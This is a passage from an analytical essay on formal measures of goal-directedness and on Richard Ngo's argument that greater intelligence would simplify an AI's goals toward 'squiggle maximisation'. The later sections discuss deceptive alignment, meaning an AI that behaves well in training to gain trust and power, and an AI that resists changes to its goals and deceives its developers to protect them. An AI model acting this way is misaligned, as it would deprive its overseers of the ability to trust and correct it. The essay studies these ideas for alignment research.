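The optimal policy that the program prints for a simple goal in a simple environment is therefore simple too. When several policies tie for best, this is guaranteed only for the first on the program's list, which is the one it prints. If U is always zero, for example, every policy is optimal, including those with extremely long descriptions.

Chess shows a problem with this as an account of competence. The rules and the aim take a few pages to describe, and a program that searches every line of play to the end takes little more. A perfect chess player therefore has a short description, although no computer could ever run it. A strong engine that plays imperfectly but in reasonable time may have a longer description, because it may rely on a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers.

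The difference in length between a policy and the goal it serves cannot measure intelligence, even though elaborate behaviour from a short goal looks like a sign of thought. The inequality shows that the policy can never be longer than the goal by more than K(ζ) + c, no matter how hard it was to find, because description length counts the bits in a program and ignores how long the program runs. A measure of the work of optimising has to count computation as well.

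### Competence when the goal is supplied

Legg and Hutter avoid the problem of finding an agent's goal by supplying one, in the form of a reward. Written as a formula, their measure of the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ with a bounded total reward, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter compare the use of rewards to testing animals, which we cannot tell what to do and have to guide with food. They note a drawback of such tests, which is that solving the task gets mixed up with learning what the task is.

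Environments with shorter descriptions get more weight, so rewards in simple environments count most, and Legg and Hutter's examples are accordingly simple. One environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, so the best policy is to alternate between "up" and "down". An agent that keeps no record of its last action cannot learn this. Another environment contains a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a much larger one, so an agent that considers only its next reward never climbs.

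An environment's difficulty need not match the length of its description. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its long description gives it little weight in Υ, regardless of how easy it is. The measure also depends heavily on the programming language used to describe environments. Vanessa Kosoy points out that in some languages AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest score, repeats one action for ever because its prior gives enough weight to the possibility that any other action leads to permanently low reward.

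Υ measures how well an agent earns rewards set from outside. Comparing an agent's competence with the complexity of its own goals requires a measure that infers those goals from its behaviour.

### Goals as a gap in cost

Kosoy proposed such a measure. It starts with a cost C for a program that produces a circuit, which runs the policy. C is a weighted sum of the program's length and the time and memory needed to produce the circuit and to run it, with the times entering as logarithms. If each doubling of time adds one bit to C, then trying 2^n possibilities, which takes about 2^n steps, adds about as much to C as writing down n bits.

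A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ) + C(U) + g.

Here D(ζ) is the complexity of the prior, which Kosoy measures by how far ζ is from a universal prior that gives some weight to every environment and the most weight to simple ones. In words, any policy that does as well must have a complexity of at least the sum of the prior's complexity, the utility function's complexity, and g.

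Suppose the prior takes 300 bits to describe, the utility function takes 200, and the simplest policy that does as well takes 10,000. Then g is 10,000 − 300 − 200 = 9,500. The trivial utility function, which rewards exactly what the policy does, doesn't give a high g. Anyone who has that function can read the policy off it, so it takes about 10,000 bits too, and g is close to zero even if the prior takes none. The empty utility function doesn't give a high g either, because a policy that does nothing scores just as well on it and takes almost no bits to describe.

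This is why the definition avoids part of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They show that the degenerate splits still come close to the lowest total complexity when running time is counted. Kosoy's definition instead requires a goal to be much simpler than any policy that serves it equally well, and neither the trivial nor the empty goal meets that condition. It handles opposite rewards by assumption, because it measures only how well the agent serves U, not how badly. An agent that reliably ruined its own plans would therefore appear to have the opposite of its actual goal.

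Under this definition, if two policies have the same U and ζ, the one with the higher g also gets more utility on average. The proof takes the largest value of g for each policy. If the first policy's value is higher, then some policy does at least as well as the second and is simpler than any policy that does at least as well as the first. This simpler policy must do worse than the first, so the second must too.

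Kosoy first held that, because of the inequality, the definition only made sense if the complexity measure included computation, and later corrected this. A version based on description length alone is also possible, because the universal prior is a mixture of computable environments that no program can compute. This prior adds nothing to D, while K(ζ) is infinite, so the inequality no longer limits g. In this version, any policy with infinite g must be uncomputable. When a short program does compute the prior, g can exceed the length of that program by at most a constant. The measure must therefore still include computation if it is to attribute much intelligence to an ordinary machine.

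An agent might also score highly for several quite different goals. Kosoy conjectured that this cannot happen to a sufficiently intelligent agent. Under the conjecture, if such an agent's policy scores highly for two pairs of prior and utility function, the best policy for one pair is nearly the best for the other. Kosoy later came to think that the formal statement was false, though another version might hold. Even a true version would not identify the utility function, because two different functions can have the same best policy. So a high g shows that an agent's behaviour serves some comparatively simple goal efficiently, but it may not show which one.

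### Agents, devices and mice

Other measures are based on whether attributing goals to a system helps to predict its behaviour. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system's behaviour from its mechanism (the physical stance) and predicting it by treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is a utility function plus a tendency to make random errors. In the general version, each extra bit in the length of a rule or utility function halves its prior probability. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of explanation, then updates them based on what the system does.

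A falling stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, while saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally long. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that suggests moves counts as an agent, even though it only reacts to the position on the board. Its mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

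Orseau and colleagues tested a simplified version in a small grid containing four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on its last move and the contents of the square ahead, while an agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The figures below are surprise scores, which are the negative natural logarithm of the probability each kind of explanation assigned to the path. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the lower-scoring explanation.

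| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The third row shows that a system can count as an agent without being very good at reaching its goal. The fifth row's result depends on letting agents change goals. When Orseau and colleagues required a single goal throughout, the score for an agent rose to 92.1, and the device became the better explanation. The result for the wall-follower is less informative because the test considered only the four balloons as possible goals, so it could not have detected a goal of avoiding walls.

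The general version has the same problem as the inequality. If only length counts, a device can contain a general-purpose planner and a copy of the agent's utility function. The agent explanation's advantage over the device explanation is then at most the length of the planner, which is fixed. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for running time as well. But agents' planning time isn't penalised, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of an agent's utility function. This correction might be sensible, but it also makes the measure less likely to find complex goals, for a reason unrelated to any agent's behaviour.

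*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which has no penalty on length. It compares two predictions of what a system will do. The first comes from a model of an agent that pursues a given utility function with some degree of reliability and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The second treats all actions as equally likely. The score is how much higher the natural log probability of the system's actions is, on average, under the first prediction than under the second, using the reliability that fits best.

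Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model predicts exactly that, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

For a coin toss the figure is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because under this measure perfect failure is equally strong evidence that the outcome is not an accident. The measure therefore does not distinguish a reward from its negative, although MacDermott and colleagues note that it could if scores for doing worse than chance were made negative.

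To avoid the trivial utility function, the observer chooses which variables the system's goal might involve, excluding the system's own actions. If the actions are included, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it produces. If the observer leaves out the variable the goal actually involves, the score can be misleadingly low.

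MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along one edge, where wind sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. As they made the policy more random, its score fell towards zero, both for the true reward and for the best-fitting utility function they could find. In a second test they made the task easier by enlarging the target region from one square along each of two edges to as many as four, and computed the best policy each time. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so looked like an agent that wanted only those.

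In that test, the measure indicated a narrower goal than the one the agent's policy was built to serve. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's actions can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the agent scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. Suppose a person works only to earn money, spends it all on a complicated set of causes, and affects those causes through work only by earning the money. The person's work will look at least as much like the pursuit of money as the pursuit of the causes, so this evidence cannot show whether money is the objective or a means to it.

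The mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time may be half-hearted, or it may have a poor sense of smell. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these cases by comparing an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. An agent that is poor at measuring blocks may build a bad tower and still score 1. By this measure, a mouse whose nose is right 80 per cent of the time, and which always follows it, is fully goal-directed, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give it 0.19. So whether competence correlates with goal-directedness depends partly on whether the measure of goal-directedness already counts competence.

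### What the observer puts in

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because every score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The scores do measure only that fit, but they aren't arbitrary, because once an observer has fixed a list of goals and a way of weighing them, the behaviour determines the result. For example, Orseau and colleagues' setup didn't guarantee that the circling path would fit their agents so badly.

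*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally, and carries its goal perfectly into new situations, and if the investigator can design those situations. This method resembles learning someone's tastes by offering them a series of bets. It rules out the trivial utility function because the investigator can vary everything except the goal. But the assumptions are demanding. If the agent is wrong about its environment, a sensible choice can look like evidence of a strange goal.

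The penalty for complexity is the part that matters most for whether competent agents have simpler objectives, and neither Kosoy nor Orseau and colleagues discover it by observing agents. Some such penalty, or another restriction, is needed to exclude the trivial utility function, but the sizes of the penalties for complexity, time and memory are all choices. A common estimate puts the number of possible chess games at about 10^120. If each doubling of running time adds one bit to the penalty, searching all of them adds only about 400 bits. At that rate, a perfect chess player could not get anywhere near a g of 9,500. A larger penalty for time would give the same player a much higher g.

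Kosoy's definition also limits how complex an agent's goal can be. An agent's own policy is one of the policies that do as well as it does, so the policy must itself meet the condition on cost. Rearranging gives

C(U) ≤ C(π) − D(ζ) − g.

If two systems each have a 10,000-bit policy and a 300-bit prior, one with a g of 9,500 can have a utility function of at most 200 bits, while one with a g of 5,000 can have a utility function of up to 4,700 bits. Someone who compared many systems with policies and priors of these sizes might find that the more intelligent ones had simpler goals, but this could follow entirely from the definition of g.

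The limit is looser for systems with more complex policies. Suppose another system has a prior of 300 bits and a utility function of 5,000 bits, and every policy that does as well takes at least 50,000 bits to describe. Its g is 44,700, so it counts as far more intelligent than the system with a g of 9,500, although its goal is 25 times as complex. Penalising complexity therefore doesn't mean that more competent agents must have simpler goals, provided that matching their extra competence takes a complex enough policy.

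Measures like that of Orseau and colleagues can create the opposite impression. Suppose a system has four possible moves at each step, and its goal always makes exactly one of them best. If it always makes the best move, each step gives two bits of evidence for the goal over the hypothesis that it moves at random. If it makes the best move half the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, each step gives only about 0.2 bits on average. A goal that takes 200 bits to describe needs 200 bits of evidence to become as likely as random movement. The first system provides that much in 100 steps, and the second in about 960. After 500 steps, an observer would credit the competent system with the 200-bit goal but would still think the less competent one was more likely moving at random, even if both had the same goal.

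## The argument that better compression simplifies goals

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published an argument that greater intelligence would itself make an agent's goals simpler. He was trying to reconstruct the reasoning of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who gave the squiggle maximiser its name. Ngo presents the argument without endorsing it, and doesn't claim that Yudkowsky would endorse it either. It has three steps:

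1. As agents become more intelligent, strong forces compress their representations, meaning their internal descriptions of things.
2. The simplest goals are decomposable and broad in scope, which makes them resemble the goals of a squiggle maximiser.
3. Increasingly intelligent AIs will therefore drift towards squiggle maximisation.

The argument first treats intelligence as the ability to find patterns and use them. Someone who recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can store "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel. Prediction is closely linked to compression. If a model gives a probability of one quarter to the word that comes next, a good code can record that word in two bits, whereas picking it from a list of 65,536 words without prediction takes sixteen. Ngo cites the success of AI systems trained by prediction as support. The argument requires that an agent compress its representations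 somehow, but it doesn't depend on the method. Since an AI has to represent its goals, Ngo assumes that it compresses them along with its other representations.

The second step concerns decomposable goals, which an agent can evaluate by scoring separate parts of the world and adding up the scores. The paperclip maximiser's goal is an example, because each paperclip adds to the total for every second it lasts, whatever happens elsewhere. Justice is different, since nobody could measure the amount of justice in a cubic nanometre. Ngo expects decomposable goals to be simpler because they don't have to describe how the parts interact. The most decomposable goals would concern very small regions, hence the molecular squiggles.

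Scope is how widely a goal applies. An AI that wants as many squiggles as possible in one room soon runs out of uses for extra resources. But "room" is a human concept with many unclear cases, so Ngo thinks the goal would be simpler if it covered "this planet" or "our lightcone" (everywhere a signal sent from here and now could reach at the speed of light).

Training seems to prevent the third step, because an AI that made squiggles instead of doing its job would get less reward. Ngo's answer is deceptive alignment, in which an AI with unwanted goals behaves well during training so that people will trust it and give it more power later. AIs with almost any broad goal could adopt this strategy, and they would all behave in much the same way, so reward would no longer favour one of these goals over another. Regularisation, the part of training that discourages unnecessary complexity in the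 network, could still gradually simplify the goal while the behaviour stayed the same.

### The same goal in fewer bits

A commenter on Ngo's essay objected that compression shortens the description of a goal without changing the goal. Suppose a simple AI has to pick a number from 1 to 10, and its goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. It then learns the concept of an even number and stores its goal as "pick an even number". The new description is shorter, but the AI still accepts the same numbers.

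K(U) hasn't changed, and K(U|W) has hardly changed, because a short program can generate the even numbers without the world model W. Only the description the AI can build from its own concepts has become shorter.

K(U|W) falls substantially when the agent learns something about the world that no short program could have generated. Suppose the heating controller with 10,000 rooms aims to warm a set of rooms that looks random. It then learns from a staff directory which rooms people use, and these turn out to be the same rooms. Its goal can now be described as "warm the rooms in use", so K(U|W) drops from about 10,000 bits to perhaps a few dozen. K(U) stays at about 10,000 bits, and the controller heats the same rooms as before.

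The gap between the two lengths can be about as large as the description of the world model itself. A program can always produce U by first producing W and then working out U from it, so

K(U) ≤ K(W) + K(U|W) + a small term.

If W takes a billion bits to describe, a goal that takes 50 bits to describe given W could take up to about a billion bits without it. The full range of human values could be one such goal for an agent that understood people well enough.

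Another commenter made a similar point about neural networks. A network first converts what it observes into features, such as "there is a dog here", and a goal then scores the features. The scoring rule may be very short, but a goal defined over the network's observations also includes the whole procedure for recognising dogs. Ngo replied that the representation of a dog should include the neurons for fur, noses and barking, because otherwise every concept with its own neuron would be equally simple. Counting a concept's parts towards its length avoids that problem but weakens the argument in another way, because some of the concepts that only intelligent agents can acquire are then long, and those agents could build goals from them.

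The savings from a simpler goal also look small. Carlsmith imagines a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, that uses at most 1 per cent of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, so replacing a goal that contained its own copy of "honesty" with a one-parameter goal would free at most about a millionth of the network. The real saving would be even smaller, because the model needs to understand honesty anyway and its goal can point to the existing concept.

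Pointing to a complicated concept might take more bits than pointing to a simple one. Carlsmith considers a model that stores its concepts in order of size, with pleasure in 15th place and *wabi-sabi* in 125,355th. The first position takes four binary digits to write and the second takes seventeen, so the simpler goal saves thirteen bits. Nobody knows whether networks store concepts in anything like this way.

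One reason to expect goals and beliefs to be compressed together, according to Ngo, is that the line between them is blurred. Wanting something as a means is much like believing that it would help, and wanting it for its own sake is much like believing that it would be good. But compressing beliefs can make an agent more competent, because a shorter theory that fits the evidence often predicts new observations better. Shortening a goal doesn't improve predictions in this way, though it may save some memory or make decisions easier, so the pressure to shorten goals need not be as strong.

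### When a goal no longer fits the world

Ngo's main reply is that an agent cannot carry some goals unchanged from one ontology to another. Someone who believes the earth is flat might want to reach its edge. Once they learn it is round, that goal becomes very complicated, because they can only represent it by imagining a different world in which the laws of physics are wrong and a vast conspiracy has faked the photographs from space. Ngo thinks they would more naturally adopt a related goal that is simple in their new ontology, such as going into space, reaching the poles or exploring new frontiers.

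A goal can also become awkward even when the thing it is about still exists. Suppose someone who thinks of air as a basic substance has a goal about air, then learns that air is about 78 per cent nitrogen, 21 per cent oxygen and 0.93 per cent argon. They have to decide whether a slightly different mixture counts as air, and whether the same mixture counts at a very different pressure. They might switch to a goal about gases in general instead of settling every case arbitrarily, until "gas" becomes an awkward category too.

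A counting argument supports Ngo here. Fewer than 2^50 descriptions are shorter than 50 bits. If an agent's old ontology could express 2^100 different goals and every one of them became shorter than 50 bits, then on average more than 2^50 old goals would share each new description, and most of the differences between them would be lost. A change of ontology can shorten a few goals and keep them intact, as with the even numbers, but not all of them. For example, there are 1,024 possible sets of whole numbers from 1 to 10, and few have a name as short as "even".

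In the example of the even numbers, the original list does not cover 12. An AI that has stored its goal as "pick an even number" will accept 12 if someone offers it, but one that has stored it as "pick an even number up to ten" will refuse. Both descriptions match the list on every number it covers. A preference for short descriptions can therefore determine what an agent wants in new situations without contradicting anything it wanted before.

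The commenter accepted that different old goals might merge in a more compact ontology. But they expected that translating the new goal back into the old terms would nearly recover the original, much as Einstein's theory of gravity gives Newton's results for slow, light objects. Whether this holds depends on how the agent translates the goal.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes one method for translating an agent's utility function U when the agent adopts a new model of the world with different states. A map φ matches each new state s with the old state it most resembles, or with a mixture of old states. The agent then scores s as U(φ(s)). The method chooses φ, together with a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. This choice does not depend on the length of the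 translated goal.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map the program found matches each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle square counts as about half the old second and half the old third. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

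The same map can make a goal longer. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of its four squares, the translated goal would assign a value of 1 to the fourth of the five squares, about 0.5 to the middle one and 0 to the rest. An agent under the pressure Ngo describes might round this off to "stand on the fourth square", which would be simpler but would discard part of what the old goal implied. The method is only a proof of concept, since it works for small models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones.

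Some concepts are guaranteed to survive a change of ontology. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. The first agent's variable can always be worked out from the second's if it meets two conditions:

- The variable accounts for everything the observations have in common, so that they are independent of each other given its value.
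- Each observation is enough by itself to reveal the variable's value.

The second agent's variable needs to meet only the first condition. Temperature meets both for well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium, because the parts all have the same temperature and their detailed states are otherwise unrelated. A goal of keeping the gas at 20 degrees could therefore carry over to any model that explains the same observations, even one in which atoms are not basic objects.

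Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions give this guarantee. The second agent might use one of the observations as its hidden variable, and the first agent's concept can be recovered from that only if the observation reveals it. But their theorem doesn't cover the concept of the edge of the earth, because people who think the earth is flat and people who think it is round disagree about what a ship would find if it kept sailing west. The theorem also guarantees only that the old concept can be computed from the new one, not that the computation is short.

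The dispute is largely about how much weight an agent gives to simplicity when it revises a goal. Suppose it replaces U with the goal U′ that minimises

K(U′|W′) + λ × (how far U′ departs from U),

where W′ is its new world model. If λ is large, the agent stays close to its old goal and accepts a long description. If λ is zero, it adopts whatever goal is shortest, and the old one has no influence. Ngo's own examples imply that λ is well above zero, since going into space and reaching the poles are both recognisable substitutes for reaching the edge of the earth. His earlier essay *Value systematization*, on how people reorganise many values under a few principles, likewise describes a trade-off between simplicity and keeping existing values.

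Small departures could still add up, because an agent that redefines its goal in terms of gases instead of air, and later in terms of something else, compares each new goal with the previous one, not the first. After enough changes of ontology, its goal could be very different from the original. This is the strongest argument for a long-run drift towards simplicity, but it requires the agent's basic concepts to keep failing. An agent with a goal about temperature might go through the same scientific revolutions and hardly need to revise that goal.

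### More things to care about

Even if each representation gets shorter, a more intelligent agent may have more of them. As another commenter pointed out, a mouse has no representation of differential calculus at all, rather than a clumsy one that people have managed to compress. The mathematician Terence Tao probably represents calculus more compactly than most people do, but he also represents a great deal of mathematics that they cannot. Goals may follow the same pattern. A dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled paramecium's, and a person's seem more complex than a dog's. Tao also wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand.

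Suppose an agent cares about 100 things and needs 100 bits to describe each, or 10,000 bits in all. If it learned to describe each in 20 bits but came to care about 1,000 things, its goals would take 20,000 bits. Ngo's inference from shorter representations to simpler goals fails in this case, even though all of the agent's original representations have shrunk.

The objection doesn't show that goals become more complex as agents become more competent. A paramecium can store very little, so the comparison with dogs and people also fits the view that competence only raises the limit on how complex goals can be. An agent can also represent something without wanting it for its own sake. Tao's many theorems might all serve one simple aim, such as understanding mathematics, and we couldn't tell from what he works on whether they did.

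Introspection doesn't settle the question either. Ngo reports that his own mind often tries hard to simplify his moral goals, but the commenter who gave the even-numbers example says that becoming wiser has always deepened their appreciation of how complicated the things they care about are. They also suspect that the argument proves too much, because people's desires seem to change more slowly than they would under constant pressure to compress them.

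Greater intelligence also makes new simple goals possible. A physicist, unlike a dog, can want something that has a short description in terms of quantum fields. But the finer distinctions that make new simple goals possible also make new complex ones possible, so they give no reason to expect the average goal to become simpler.

Yudkowsky himself allows that a superintelligence could have complicated goals. In the comments on Ngo's essay, he gave a roughly one in four chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles, and said the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He also wrote that he wouldn't be shocked if its goals were far more complicated than human ones. Training might create preferences much faster than evolution did, and some of them might survive the AI's reflection on its goals. Random details might also enter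 early in that reflection and become permanent.

### Whether squiggles are the simplest goals

Decomposability and simplicity are separate properties. Suppose the heating controller's goal is to match a random pattern of warm and cold rooms, with one point for each room that matches. This goal is perfectly decomposable, but describing it takes about 10,000 bits because each room has its own target. Now suppose the goal is to make the number of warm rooms odd. This goal fits in a sentence, but it can't be split into scores for individual rooms, because whether warming a room achieves the goal or ruins it depends on all the others.

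The paperclip goal is short mainly because it applies the same rule everywhere. If a goal scores every region of the world with one rule u and adds up the scores, its description needs only u, a way of dividing the world into regions and an instruction to add. The size of the regions affects the description's length much less, since the rule for a very small region could be longer than the rule for a large one.

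Image-recognition networks also give some reason to doubt that compression leads to small-scale goals. In one common design, early layers respond to small patches of an image, and later layers combine those responses into features such as "there is a dog", which depend on much of the picture. A commenter observed that these later features are more compressed in Ngo's sense. If an AI built its goals from its most compressed features, it might care about large structures rather than molecules.

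Yudkowsky expects small squiggles for a different reason, which doesn't require the AI's goal to become simpler. If each object of a certain kind scores one point, an AI with limited resources will make each object as small as it can be while it still scores. An AI with a fairly complicated idea of what counts as a clock could end up filling space with tiny clocks. So even if an AI covered the universe with small repeated objects, this would be weak evidence that compression had simplified its goal. Yudkowsky considers the size and simplicity of the squiggles unimportant to his case that AI is dangerous.

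The complexity of a goal's scope depends even more on the choice of language. In the language of physics, "in this room" seems more complex than "in our lightcone", because only the lightcone has an exact definition. If someone knocks through a wall, it is unclear whether the space on the other side belongs to the room. An AI maximizing the number of squiggles in the room would have a strong incentive to explore such cases, so a complete statement of its goal would have to settle them.

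But a narrow goal can be defined without the concept of a room, for example as "within five metres of this point", which is also fairly exact. Both this goal and the lightcone goal must specify "here", and the narrow goal must also specify a distance. Choosing one of 1,024 distances takes ten bits. If each extra bit halved a goal's probability, the broad goal would be about a thousand times as likely, but a weaker preference for simplicity would favour it by much less.

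For a system trained on human writing, the comparison could go the other way. An efficient code gives the shortest labels to the concepts that come up most often. A concept that accounts for one use in a thousand gets a label of about ten bits, and one that accounts for one in a million gets about twenty. People write about rooms far more often than lightcones, so "in this room" may well be the shorter description.

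The simplest goals may not be about the physical universe. One commenter suggested viewing an AI as a function from digital inputs to digital outputs, which makes any goal about arrangements of matter look complicated. A goal about the inputs themselves, such as receiving a high reward signal, might be much shorter to specify. It would also not need translating when the agent's model of the world changes, since de Blanc notes that the agent's possible inputs stay the same.

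Ngo acknowledges that arguments about which goals are simplest are vague and speculative. He favoured goals with no limit in an earlier version of his essay, until the researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate standard conditions of rationality. Even the lightcone becomes less clear if there are many universes.

### Drift behind good behaviour

The third step still needs a process that replaces an AI's goal with a simpler one. Ngo relies on deceptive alignment for this, because it removes reward's influence on the goal. Once an AI behaves equally well whatever its long-term goal is, even a weak pressure towards simplicity could determine that goal, given enough time.

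That pressure may be very weak. If each bit takes one parameter, Carlsmith's figure of 50 bits for pointing to a concept would take up one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Other effects of training could easily outweigh this pressure.

Simplifying the network might also remove the goal entirely. A deceptive AI has to represent what it ultimately wants, work out that good behaviour will help it achieve that, and then find out what earns reward. An AI that simply wants reward can skip the first two steps and behave identically in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that "simplicity" in these discussions usually refers to the goal alone, not to all the weights involved in pursuing it. It suggests that a deceptive AI's other tendencies might gradually disappear if they were never used in training, leaving an AI that just seeks reward.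 In that case, pressure towards simplicity would lead away from squiggles.

The AI might also resist changes to its goals. Ngo observes that it has reason to, because changed goals would no longer serve what it wants now, and that it might give up some intelligence to keep its current ones. This objection applies however intelligent the AI becomes. It also exposes a tension in the argument, since an AI that deceives its developers to protect its goal would also want to stop that goal from drifting. It might not be able to, because training changes the network's weights and the AI may not know how to influence those changes.

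A strong, unchecked pressure toward simplicity could give an AI a goal unrelated to its training. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that learns to collect gold coins in training. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal for an AI with a detailed model of the world, the AI would end up wanting hydrogen instead. Carlsmith doubts this and notes that the usual stories about deceptive AIs give them goals much closer to their training, such as collecting gold objects of every kind.

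## Whether reflection makes values simpler

In a follow-up essay, Ngo revised his first premise, that greater intelligence compresses an agent's representations. Heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use. In theory, all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model, physicists' account of the fundamental particles, but working out most of the model's large-scale consequences is very hard. So people and language models store huge numbers of facts that they could in principle derive. Ngo expects superintelligences to do the same, because looking up a fact would still be faster than deriving it.

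Chess programs trade storage for speed on a large scale. The correct result of any position with seven pieces or fewer follows from the rules, which fill a few pages. Programmers have computed these results and stored them in tables that take up many terabytes, because an engine can look up a result much faster than it can search for one.

Ngo's own example is a park ranger who knows many facts about the animals in the park and then learns the theory of evolution. Suppose the ranger remembers 1,000 facts of 100 bits each, and the theory takes 5,000 bits and is enough to rederive 600 of them. Forgetting those 600 would cut the total from 100,000 bits to 45,000. But the ranger needs the facts at hand and so keeps them all, which raises the total to 105,000. The theory helps by organising the facts. Scattered observations become cases of kin altruism (helping relatives) or costly signalling,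 and the ranger can make better guesses about a species that has just moved into the park.

Ngo calls knowledge systematic to the extent that it forms a hierarchy in which simple ideas at the top are enough to rederive the details below. He compares simple representations to a company with few employees, and systematic ones to a company that may be enormous but has few rival power blocs. His revised premise is that intelligence makes representations more systematic. He supports this with intuitions and analogies, not a proof.

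*Value systematization* applies the same idea to values. An agent systematises its values when it learns to represent them as special cases of simpler, broader ones. This could simplify the agent's objectives even if its memory keeps growing. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake might decide that only welfare matters and that honesty usually promotes it. They may still remember detailed rules about honesty, but those rules are now a means of promoting welfare. Ngo notes that utilitarians, who aim to maximise total welfare, usually rely on such rules because calculating from first principles every time would be slow. He also notes that simpler values might need more complex strategies, so it is unclear how much simpler the whole agent would become.

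### Conflicts and edge cases

Ngo gives two reasons why goals might become systematic as beliefs do, even though goals don't have to match reality. The line between goals and beliefs is blurred, and systematic goals have practical advantages. An agent with many conflicting goals and no way to settle the conflicts will struggle to act coherently. An agent that pursues its goals very hard will also seek out unusual cases that its concepts don't clearly cover.

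An AI that wants to increase the area of forest will soon consider the easiest things to produce that might count as forest, such as a grid of saplings or a hillside of tall bamboo. Deciding 1,000 such cases arbitrarily would add 1,000 bits to its goal, whereas a principle that settled them all might add only 50. Ngo sees the same choice in ethics. Philosophers faced with an awkward thought experiment either add exceptions to their theory or accept a conclusion that seems wrong.

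In the comments on *Value systematization*, Ngo argues that conflicting moral rules often give no definite answer. His example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts or stops it. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that sends the trolley towards one person, but wrong to push someone into its path. They may also think it makes no moral difference whether someone uses a lever or their hands.

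Commenters pointed out several ways to settle such conflicts without finding a unifying principle. An agent could follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people constantly do. It could add a special case, such as "in this situation, the first rule wins". Or it could score each option on every value and add up the weighted scores. Ngo objected that the answer would depend heavily on the weights. That is true, but the agent would still have an answer, and ten weights of ten bits each would add only 100 bits to the description of its values. Conflicts give an agent a reason to adopt a way of making trade-offs, which may make the description of its values longer.

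Systematisation doesn't always favour the shortest goal either. Ngo suggests that an AI that values both obedience and appearing trustworthy might combine them into "getting high reward". This goal is very simple during training but has no clear meaning once training stops. He expects further systematisation to push the AI towards goals that apply in more situations. Those goals could well be longer. The result also depends on the starting values. An AI that values obedience and human morality might instead end up wanting to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

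### What consistency requires

According to money-pump arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money for nothing. For example, an agent that cares only about which fruit it has might pay to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry, and the cherry for an apple. It ends up with an apple again and less money, and a trader can repeat the process until the agent's money runs out. A competent agent would presumably avoid this.

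Reversing any one of the agent's three preferences stops the pump. The three possible reversals produce the rankings cherry-banana-apple, banana-apple-cherry and apple-cherry-banana, which are equally long, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one of them. An agent may not need a ranking at all, because if it remembers that it started with the apple, it can refuse the swap that would give the apple back.

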